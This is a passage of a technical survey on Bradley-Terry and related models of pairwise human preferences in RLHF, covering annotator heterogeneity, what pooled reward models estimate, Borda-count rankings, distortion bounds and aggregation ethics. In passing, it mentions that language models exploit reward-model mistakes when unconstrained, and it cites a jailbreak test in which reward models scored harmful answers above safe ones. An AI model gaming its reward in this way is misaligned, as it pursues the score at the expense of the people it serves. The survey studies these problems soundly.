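# Statistical models of pairwise human preferences when annotators differ

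## Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A pairwise comparison records which of two things a person judged better. Statisticians have used such comparisons since the 1920s to assign numbers to qualities that nobody can measure directly. The best-known model for them is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Sports analysts use it to rank teams, and developers of large language models use it to turn people's choices between chatbot responses into a score, called the reward. The developers then train their models to write responses that score highly.

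A dataset may contain choices from thousands of annotators, who are crowdworkers, contractors, or sometimes ordinary users. Researchers usually fit one reward to all the choices and ignore who made each one. This pooled model treats the data as if a single person had answered every question. How much harm that does depends on how the annotators differ, and the possible remedies depend on whether the dataset records who made each choice.

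### One comparison and its use in training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a collection of conversations described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024). A user asks who the president of South Africa is. The model Flan-T5-XXL replies "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. This comparison is recorded as a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. A full record would also include the annotator $s$, the time, and which response appeared first on the screen, but the standard fitting procedure uses only $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$.

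Data collectors often discard further information, such as the strength of each preference. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with an Anthropic model and, at each turn, chose one of two candidate responses to continue with. The interface also let them mark how strong their preference was. The team dropped comparisons marked at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

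The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, swapped for a layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. Once engineers have fitted it to the comparisons, they use it to train the language model $\pi$ that will talk to users. That model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often Proximal Policy Optimization) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

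$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the second term, averaged over prompts, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the model tends to wander off and exploit mistakes in the reward. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to the comparisons in one step. It rests on the same choice probability, so the same questions about annotators arise.

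### From two rewards to a probability

Give the two responses rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and write $\Delta = r_1 - r_2$. Suppose that the person choosing perceives $r_1 + \varepsilon_1$ and $r_2 + \varepsilon_2$ and picks whichever is larger. The two noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. Response 1 wins when $\varepsilon_2 < \varepsilon_1 + \Delta$. If $\varepsilon_1$ happens to equal $z$, the chance of that is $\exp(-e^{-(z+\Delta)})$. Averaging over all values of $z$, and substituting $u = e^{-z}$, gives

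$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing response 1 equal the difference in rewards.

A reward difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$, so the response with the higher reward wins about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Bai and colleagues equate one unit of reward with about 174 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

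The Bradley-Terry model assumes Gumbel noise more for mathematical convenience than because of evidence about people. Gaussian noise leads to Louis Thurstone's older model (1927), which replaces $\sigma$ with the normal cumulative distribution function. Once the rewards are rescaled, the two models give similar probabilities. For a reward difference of 1, Bradley-Terry gives 73%, and Thurstone's formula gives 72% after the difference is divided by 1.7.

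The Bradley-Terry formula can arise from different sources of randomness, and the source affects how to interpret a choice rate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that each annotator has a private deviation from the common reward for every response and always picks the response with the higher total. The only randomness is in which annotator gets the question. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula follows if the randomness is instead in the act of comparing. So a 73% choice rate for a response could mean that every annotator has a 73% chance of choosing it, or that 73% of annotators would always choose it.

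There is some evidence that individual annotators' preferences waver. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts scored by the same PRISM annotator and counted a conflict when the scores differed by at least 15 points. For the median annotator, more than half of the pairs conflicted. Some of those gaps may be reasonable reactions to different wording, and PRISM's 100-point slider adds noise, as Kirk and colleagues concede. Still, that rate is high, and measuring it requires data that records which annotator gave each score.

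The pooled model can accommodate either source of noise, provided that the noise follows a logistic distribution with the same scale for every pair of responses. This strong condition is implausible for questions that split people into camps, and when it fails, the pooled reward is generally biased.

### Fitting the reward

With $n$ comparisons, the reward that best explains the data maximises the log-likelihood

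$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Suppose the current reward assigns a difference of 1 to a pair of responses. The comparison adds $\log 0.731 = -0.31$ to the log-likelihood if the higher-scoring response wins, and $\log 0.269 = -1.31$ if the other wins. The size of the gradient with respect to the reward difference is one minus the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome, so it is 0.27 for the expected result and 0.73 for an upset.

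In a tournament each player can have a free-standing score. Sun and colleagues cite a chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. Responses in training data typically appear in one comparison each, which is far too few to score them separately. The reward therefore has to be a function of features that responses share. In the simplest version $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $\eta$ a list of weights, and the difference in rewards becomes

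$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \eta^\top\big[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big].$$

This is ordinary logistic regression in which the predictors are feature differences and there is no intercept. The South African president example can illustrate this with two made-up features: whether the answer is correct (weight 1.3) and its length in tens of words (weight −0.1). GPT-4's answer is correct and about thirty words longer than the other answer, which is wrong. The reward difference is $1.3 - 0.3 = 1$, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator chooses GPT-4's answer. Real reward models take $\phi$ from inside the language model (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B), and engineers train the features along with the weights.

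Bai and colleagues tested whether such probabilities are accurate by comparing how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scored response with the $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ curve. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the curve very closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. These results describe the crowd as a whole, and a reward model can be perfectly calibrated to a crowd while being badly wrong about each person in it.

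### What cancels

The likelihood depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ leaves those differences unchanged, so no number of comparisons within prompts can determine $c(x)$. A reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first response was better. This ambiguity doesn't change the best $\pi$ in training, because $c(x)$ adds the same amount to the objective whatever the language model writes.

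The same subtraction disposes of one way in which annotators differ. Some people are generous and some are harsh. One might give two answers 90 and 80 out of 100 where another gives them 40 and 30. Anyone averaging those scores has to correct for it. In a comparison, if annotator $s$ adds a personal amount $a_s$ to everything,

$$(r_1 + a_s) - (r_2 + a_s) = r_1 - r_2,$$

and the generosity has gone before the fitting starts.

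The data also carry no information about a feature's weight if the two responses in each comparison never differ in that feature, because the weight then always multiplies zero. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this to be a practical problem. They sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models and looked for traditional as opposed to secular values. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned traditional. In the other sets, annotators who would have preferred such a response could not show it.

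### Taste, precision and answering habit

Three kinds of difference survive the subtraction. Each changes the Bradley-Terry formula in its own place.

**Taste** is what an annotator wants. Each annotator has a personal reward function $r_s$, and

$$P_s(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_s(x,y_1) - r_s(x,y_2)\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the religious reply is worth 2 more than the secular one to one annotator and 1 less to another, then under the Bradley-Terry model they choose it 88% and 27% of the time, respectively. The average reward is the mean of everyone's reward functions, and it is the usual target when one model has to serve them all. For these two people, the average reward is 0.5 higher for the religious reply.

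**Precision** is how closely an annotator's choices follow the reward difference. It enters as a multiplier:

$$P_s(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r_1 - r_2)\big).$$

In the Gumbel derivation, $\beta_s$ is one over the scale of the noise, so a careless annotator has a small $\beta_s$. With a reward difference of 1, an annotator with $\beta_s = 2$ picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with $\beta_s = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets $\beta_s$ range from 1 (an ideal annotator) through 0 (someone clicking at random) to −1 (an adversary who reverses the answers and, at the same reward difference, picks the better response 27% of the time). Doubling every reward and halving every $\beta_s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Shejole and colleagues fix the overall size of the rewards to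 remove this ambiguity.

**Answering habit** is a tendency that has nothing to do with the quality of the responses, such as picking whichever comes first. If $y_1$ is the response shown first, the habit adds a term of its own:

$$P_s(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_1 - r_2 + h_s\big).$$

If $h_s = 0.5$ and the reward difference is 1, the annotator picks the better response 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. In the logistic regression, $h_s$ is the missing intercept, with a separate value for each annotator, and a suitable likelihood can remove it so that it doesn't have to be estimated.

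*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) instead models annotators' habits with a mixture. With some probability the annotator answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, and otherwise responds only to irrelevant features such as screen position. The two approaches give different predictions on easy questions. Adding 0.5 to the reward difference has almost no effect when the rewards are 5 apart, but someone who clicks the second response one time in five without reading will still be wrong about 20% of the time when the better response comes first.

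In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may leave a stronger impression, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The helpfulness ratings favour the second response by a similar margin (39.3% against 33.9%), which fits either explanation. New comparisons with the order randomised would distinguish between them.

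All of this fits in one line:

$$\log\frac{P_s}{1-P_s} = \beta_s\big[r_s(x,y_1) - r_s(x,y_2)\big] + h_s.$$

That equation cannot be estimated as it stands, because if every annotator has an unrestricted reward function, $\beta_s r_s$ is just another reward function and precision has no separate meaning. Precision is meaningful only if we assume that annotators share some notion of quality and differ in how sharply they respond to it. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicitly and lists it among the limitations of its method.

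An annotator who sincerely wants the opposite of what everyone else wants has $r_s = -r$, which gives exactly the same choices as an adversary with $\beta_s = -1$. Bugakova and colleagues rightly insist that people with a minority preference are neither spammers nor malicious, but the formula cannot distinguish them from adversaries. BARP, a model described by Shejole and colleagues, raises a similar problem. In this model, each evaluator adds a personal bonus to items from a certain group. Its designers treat the bonus as bias to remove, but mathematically it is a taste, so calling it a bias is a judgement about which preferences ought to count.

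### What the datasets record

Three public datasets recur in this work. The figures are from Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment. HH is the Anthropic data.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels linked to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
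| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Imai and colleagues give a lower count of 3,196 annotators for Community Alignment. They also confirm that the HH release does not include annotator information for individual labels.

That gap in HH matters because roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data early on, and the pool of workers changed during the project. Outsiders can't tell from the public files how much of the reward comes from a few prolific workers. Bai and colleagues selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than their labels, and later found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

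PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. Participants rated each response with a slider, and researchers convert the scores into pairs afterwards. A sample row in a public copy, *prism alignment*, also includes a timestamp, though collection lasted only a month, from 22 November to 22 December 2023. Community Alignment has far more labels per person. Its annotators pick one response out of four, and under Gumbel noise the probability that the chosen response beats each of the others still follows the Bradley-Terry formula. But the three resulting pairs come from a single decision, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be overconfident. To make the model responses more varied, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write several responses reflecting diverse values at once. In their tests, this raised the share of sets with a traditional option from 15%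 to 60%.

Several labels on the same comparison help researchers study disagreement, but some collectors merge them. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge each pair. They kept the three most similar answers, dropped tasks where even those were far apart, and then dropped tasks where the answers averaged to a tie. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect. This filtering may be sensible for a reward model meant to capture one standard of helpfulness, but if the annotators had different tastes, it removes evidence of those differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal as an open question.

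## What one pooled reward model estimates when annotators disagree

When annotators disagree, no single reward function can match all of them. With enough labels, the pooled fit still converges to a definite reward function, which recent theory describes. This function usually differs from the average reward, depends on which responses the developer compared, and gives strong preferences less influence than their strength would suggest.

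### Why the mixture is not a Bradley-Terry model

Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, each with their own taste. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma(r_s(y_1) - r_s(y_2))\big].$$

With only two responses, a pooled model can always reproduce the average of the annotators' preference probabilities, because every probability corresponds to some reward difference. With three responses, the Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds of choosing the third over the first to equal the log-odds of choosing the third over the second plus the log-odds of choosing the second over the first. Probabilities averaged across different people generally don't satisfy this equation.

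Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can't always reproduce pooled preferences. Their example has two equally common annotators whose rewards for three responses are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). Together, the annotators choose the second response over the first 73.1% of the time, the third over the second 80.6%, and the third over the first 91.7%. The log-odds are 1.00, 1.42 and 2.40. In a Bradley-Terry model the last would equal the sum of the first two, 2.42, which is too close to 2.40 for anyone to notice the difference in real data.

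A pooled reward model fits other mixtures of annotators much worse. For example, three equally common annotators might have rewards of (4, 2, 0), (0, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 4) for responses A, B and C. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, but as a group they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 59% of the time. No single assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition: each response $y$ must have a single positive number $h(y)$ such that the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are always $h(y)/h(y')$. Data have this form if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources. A developer can arrange this by having one model write good responses and another write bad ones, but it is not guaranteed when people choose the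 winners.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues also show what happens when the condition fails. Maximising the pooled likelihood on unlimited data is the same as minimising

$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} \nu(y,y')\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(y \succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big),$$

where $\nu(y,y')$ is the share of comparisons that involve this pair. The KL divergence here is between two coin flips. It measures how much log-likelihood per comparison the model loses by using its own probability in place of the true one. If the true probabilities happen to fit a Bradley-Terry model, the sum can reach zero and the fit recovers them. Otherwise the fit is a compromise, and the pairs with the most comparisons have the most say in it.

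The circle of A, B and C shows the effect of $\nu$. If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. If the developer never compares A with C, the best fit matches the other two pairs exactly by putting A's reward 0.38 above B's and B's 0.38 above C's. It then predicts that A beats C 68% of the time, although the true figure is 41%.

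In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write the mixture $p$ as a sum over groups of people, weighting each group by how likely it is to supply the label. Someone who labels a hundred times as much as a colleague therefore has a hundred times the weight in $p$. This matters for a dataset like Anthropic's HH, whose early labels came mostly from a few prolific workers.

### Ranking by Borda count

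The KL result describes the overall fit but doesn't identify which response gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) had already proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals the voters place below it.

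The proof rests on one equation. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\hat r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a \succ c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response $a$ against all the others, and the right side is the number annotators give it. Predicted wins rise with $\hat r(a)$, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher reward. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the reward can take any value for any response. Real reward models share their weights across responses, so they should follow this ordering only approximately.

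In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues placed the options on a line from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its position on the line. Half the population valued an option above 0.8 at twice its position, and the other half valued it at zero. The average value of every option therefore equals its position, so the options near 1 have the highest average. But their Borda count is only about 0.55, compared with 0.8 for an uncontroversial option at 0.7. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count and put the divisive options in the middle.

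Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to unequal sampling and to direct preference optimization. The Borda count becomes the chance that a response beats an alternative drawn from the developer's sampling distribution, so the choice of distribution can change the ranking. In their example, half the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, at 5. Its Borda count is higher than the first response's when the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives, but lower when the third makes up 4%. The example already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more wouldn't help.

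In practice, the alternatives are whatever responses the developer's models generated. Using a newer model or prompting for more varied responses can therefore change the ranking of two responses, even if no annotator has changed their mind about either.

The pooled ranking can be wrong even when the pooled model fits perfectly. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader judging summaries:

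| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but they beat each of the others 50.3% of the time, and short and long tie at 50%. A Bradley-Terry model reproduces these three probabilities exactly by putting medium about 0.01 above the other two, so a calibration check would find nothing wrong. The pooled reward does not show that two thirds of readers care a great deal about length.

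Some evidence also comes from real labels by Anthropic's crowdworkers, who judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the combined model 25%. Here the instructions differed, not the people, but the labels were pooled in the same way. Any single reward would have to compromise between the two aims, so the 25% doesn't show that this compromise is worse than the average would be.

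### Why strong preferences lose influence

The simplest case has two options and two kinds of people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, suppose that 70% of the population values an option at +1 relative to the alternative, and that the other 30% values it at $-M$. With $M = 5$ the average reward is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-5) = -0.8,$$

so the option makes people worse off on average. The share of annotators who choose it is

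$$0.7 \times \sigma(1) + 0.3 \times \sigma(-5) = 0.512 + 0.002 = 0.514,$$

and the pooled reward is the log-odds of that share, about +0.06. The sign is wrong. Making the minority's objection stronger hardly changes the result. With $M = 100$ the average falls to −29.3, while the pooled reward only falls to +0.05. The people who object were already choosing the other option more than 99% of the time, and a label has no way to record that they now object twenty times as much.

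Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more concrete example. A college-admissions chatbot learns from users who mostly come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled reward steers the chatbot away from the subject, which benefits most users a little but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

For rewards built from features, Aouad and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let annotator $s$ have feature weights $\eta_s$, and let $d$ be the difference between the features of the two responses. At the best pooled fit $\hat\eta$,

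$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[\sigma(\hat\eta^\top d)\,d\big] = \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_d\big[\sigma(\eta_s^\top d)\,d\big].$$

If $d$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, a standard identity (Stein's lemma) turns $\mathbb{E}_d[\sigma(\eta^\top d)\,d]$ into $\Sigma\,\eta\,\mathbb{E}_d[\sigma'(\eta^\top d)]$. The covariance cancels, which leaves

$$\hat\eta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[w_s\,\eta_s\big], \qquad w_s = \mathbb{E}_d\big[\sigma'(\eta_s^\top d)\big].$$

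The average reward would have $w_s = 1$ for everyone. Since $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, the weight $w_s$ is the variance of the annotator's choice, averaged over comparisons. It is largest (0.25) for someone who picks at random and shrinks as an annotator's choices become more predictable.

Suppose two independent features each have variance 1. Half the annotators care only about the first feature, with weight 1, and the other half care only about the second, with weight 5. In the average reward, the second feature's weight is five times the first's. In the pooled fit, $w_s$ is about 0.21 for the first group and 0.075 for the second, so the second feature's weight is only about 1.8 times the first's.

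For Gaussian features, annotators with very strong preferences still affect the fit, but past a certain point extra strength adds almost nothing. The weight $w_s$ shrinks in proportion to one over the strength of the preference, so the product $w_s\eta_s$ levels off instead of vanishing. In this example its size is 0.21 for a preference of strength 1 and 0.38 for strength 5, and it can never exceed 0.40. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far, for Gaussian features, when they conclude that the strongest preferences have no effect on the fit in the limit.

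Differences in taste cause this problem. If annotators share a taste and differ only in precision, all the $\eta_s$ point in the same direction, and so does any weighted average of them. The pooled ranking is then correct, although the size of the rewards may not be. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking is also correct if each person's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Real disagreements rarely meet this condition. For example, people who disagree about religion will deviate strongly on religious replies and hardly at all on recipes.

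In general, a better method of fitting the same anonymous labels can't recover the average reward, because the labels don't contain enough information. Some methods can recover it by adding an assumption. For example, Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator assumes that tastes are spread symmetrically around the average.

### How often the ranking changes

All of these examples were constructed to show the problem. To see how common it might be, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They grouped respondents by party leaning and inferred each group's rewards from the share that picked each option. They then computed the Borda ranking with all options sampled equally and looked for the smallest change in sampling that would alter that ranking.

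Changing the sampling probabilities of the options could alter the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. In half of these cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each party group. The average reward put "not at all likely" first.

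On most questions, the Borda ranking and the average reward agreed. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the parties often answered alike. The analysis probably understates disagreement, since it treats everyone with the same party leaning as having the same taste. But the search selected whichever sampling made the Borda ranking and the average reward differ, and a developer's sampling might not do so. Survey answers are also only a stand-in for chatbot responses.

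An experiment with a language model supports the same conclusion. The same team relabelled Anthropic's HH comparisons using three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model based on Llama-3-8B agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A version trained on labels that avoid the aggregation problem agreed on 93.9%, so pooling accounted for about four points of the error. The pooled reward is therefore probably a tolerable substitute for the average on many ordinary questions. The errors are concentrated in questions where groups differ in how much they care, and a developer can't identify those questions from the pooled fit alone.

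### The worst case

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far a method's average reward can fall below the best achievable. They give every annotator a reward between 0 and 1 for each response, multiplied by a precision $\beta$ that all annotators share. A method's distortion is the best average reward any language model could achieve divided by the average reward the method achieves, taken for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method can achieve as little as half the best possible average reward.

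They prove that if each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The proof uses a population in which every pair of responses splits the labels 50/50. With $\beta = 5$, 20% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special response has an average reward of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from them.

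The pooled model can do worse than this minimum. If the language model can move any distance from its starting point, the pooled model's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$.

| Precision $\beta$ | Choice rate at the largest possible difference | Best guarantee for any method | Upper limit for the pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
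| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Pooling can do little harm if no annotator has strong preferences. The harm grows as some annotators become nearly certain to choose one response over the other, because the logistic curve flattens at probabilities near 0 and 1.

Real training penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, and under that constraint the pooled model's distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly every comparison involves a response $c$ that the starting model almost never writes. The pooled model is fitted mainly to score $c$ correctly, and it ranks two other responses, $a$ and $b$, in the wrong order. The language model can't move far enough to write $c$, so only its choice between $a$ and $b$ matters. The example requires a large mismatch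 between the responses in the comparisons and those the starting model tends to write. It is unknown whether the distortion can be that bad when the two match. If the developer also picks the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, the distortion may have no upper limit, even for a fixed $\beta$.

A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, does achieve the best possible guarantee, with or without the limit on movement. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of head-to-head comparisons, and it does this without fitting a reward. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so the method can still be wrong. In the 70/30 example, it would also choose the option that 51.4% of annotators pick, even though the average reward is −0.8.

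### Is the average reward the right target?

All of this counts as error only if the average reward is what a developer should want. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of their choices, so comparisons can't reveal the constant, and a rule for combining people's rewards should rank responses the same way whatever the constants are. They prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that meets this requirement and scores each response using only people's rewards for that response must be a weighted sum, which gives the average when the weights are equal.

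A rule that picks the response with the best outcome for the worst-off person fails this test. Suppose two people give response X rewards of 4 and 1, and give response Y rewards of 2 and 2. The lowest reward is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so the rule picks Y. Now add 5 to all of the second person's rewards, which changes none of their choices. The lowest reward becomes 4 for X and 2 for Y, so the rule picks X. The average reward is higher for X in both cases.

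Aouad and colleagues appeal instead to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, and society never overrules a unanimous preference, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gölz and colleagues make a more modest case, treating high average utility as a minimum requirement for a method.

None of these arguments shows how to compare one person's reward units with another's. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large reward difference means that someone chooses consistently. A person who always rejects responses with exclamation marks has a huge reward difference there, but may not care much about it. Averaging would let that person outweigh several people who hesitate over something important to them. This seems to be the weakest point in the case for the average, and collecting more comparisons of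 the same kind wouldn't fix it.

Chakraborty and colleagues object on grounds of fairness. They want to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, so that a majority can't override a minority. In their demonstration, most simulated users want film reviews with positive sentiment and a minority wants concise ones. A model trained on a single pooled reward produced positive reviews but did not make them concise. This is stronger evidence against the pooled fit than against the average reward, which would give both preferences some weight.

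The objection still stands, because an average can be high while some people do badly. Shirali and colleagues reply that comparisons don't show who is worst off. A developer could address this by measuring everyone's reward from a common baseline, such as the starting model's response, but the choice of baseline would be a moral one rather than learned from the labels. Shirali and colleagues also accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, which a weighted sum allows. They call the choice of rule a social and policy question.

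One can also reject rewards altogether and combine only people's choices. Shirali and colleagues concede that in some settings a reward function may not exist, and that the objective would then have to use choice probabilities. On this view, the pooled model's insensitivity to how strongly people feel could be an advantage, since everyone's label counts once. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

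That is a reasonable defence of ignoring strength, but a poor defence of the Borda count, which also depends on how often each pair happened to be compared. It rewards strategic answers too. In the 70/30 example, if the majority always picked their favourite instead of choosing the other option 27% of the time, the pooled reward would rise from 0.06 to 0.86. Someone who wants to count choices and not strengths would do better with Nash learning, which doesn't depend on how often each pair was compared.

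Some of the conflict disappears if different people can receive different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole and may fail for a subgroup. Their method achieves the same optimal bound for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap, but the developer must know group membership during both training and use. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

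## What different kinds of labels reveal about disagreement

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare the same two responses and 500 choose each one. The pooled model gives both responses the same reward, which fits the labels perfectly. At least three situations could lie behind the even split:

- Everyone is unsure. Each annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either response and might answer differently tomorrow.
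- The annotators form two camps. Half would always choose the first response and half would always choose the second.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form requires an answer, so people click at random.

How a developer should react depends on why annotators disagree. If everyone is unsure, the disagreement is noise. If annotators fall into two camps, different users may need different responses. If nobody has a preference, either response will do, or the prompt may be too vague to judge. The kind of labels the developer collects determines whether they can tell these situations apart.

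### Three quantities behind one comparison

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe a comparison with three numbers. Annotator $s$ prefers the first response with probability $p_s^+$, prefers the second with probability $p_s^-$, and has no preference with probability $p_s^0$. The annotator's lean is $m_s = p_s^+ - p_s^-$, which runs from −1 (always the second response) to 1 (always the first). Across the population,

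$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_s[m_s], \qquad V = \mathrm{Var}_s(m_s), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}_s[p_s^0].$$

The average direction is $\mu$, the persistent disagreement is $V$, and the non-binary share is $\alpha$. $\mu$ is 0 in all three situations: when everyone is unsure, when there are two camps, and when the population has no preferences. If everyone is unsure, $V$ and $\alpha$ are also 0. With two camps, $V = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$. Without preferences, $V = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$.

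$V$ is the variance of people's leans, not of their answers. When everyone is equally unsure, their answers vary a great deal but their leans are all the same, so $V$ is zero. The model doesn't require the Bradley-Terry formula, or even that people have rewards.

### Anonymous forced choices

Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator with no preference settles a forced choice with a fair coin. Annotator $s$ then chooses the first response with probability

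$$p_s^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}p_s^0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + m_s),$$

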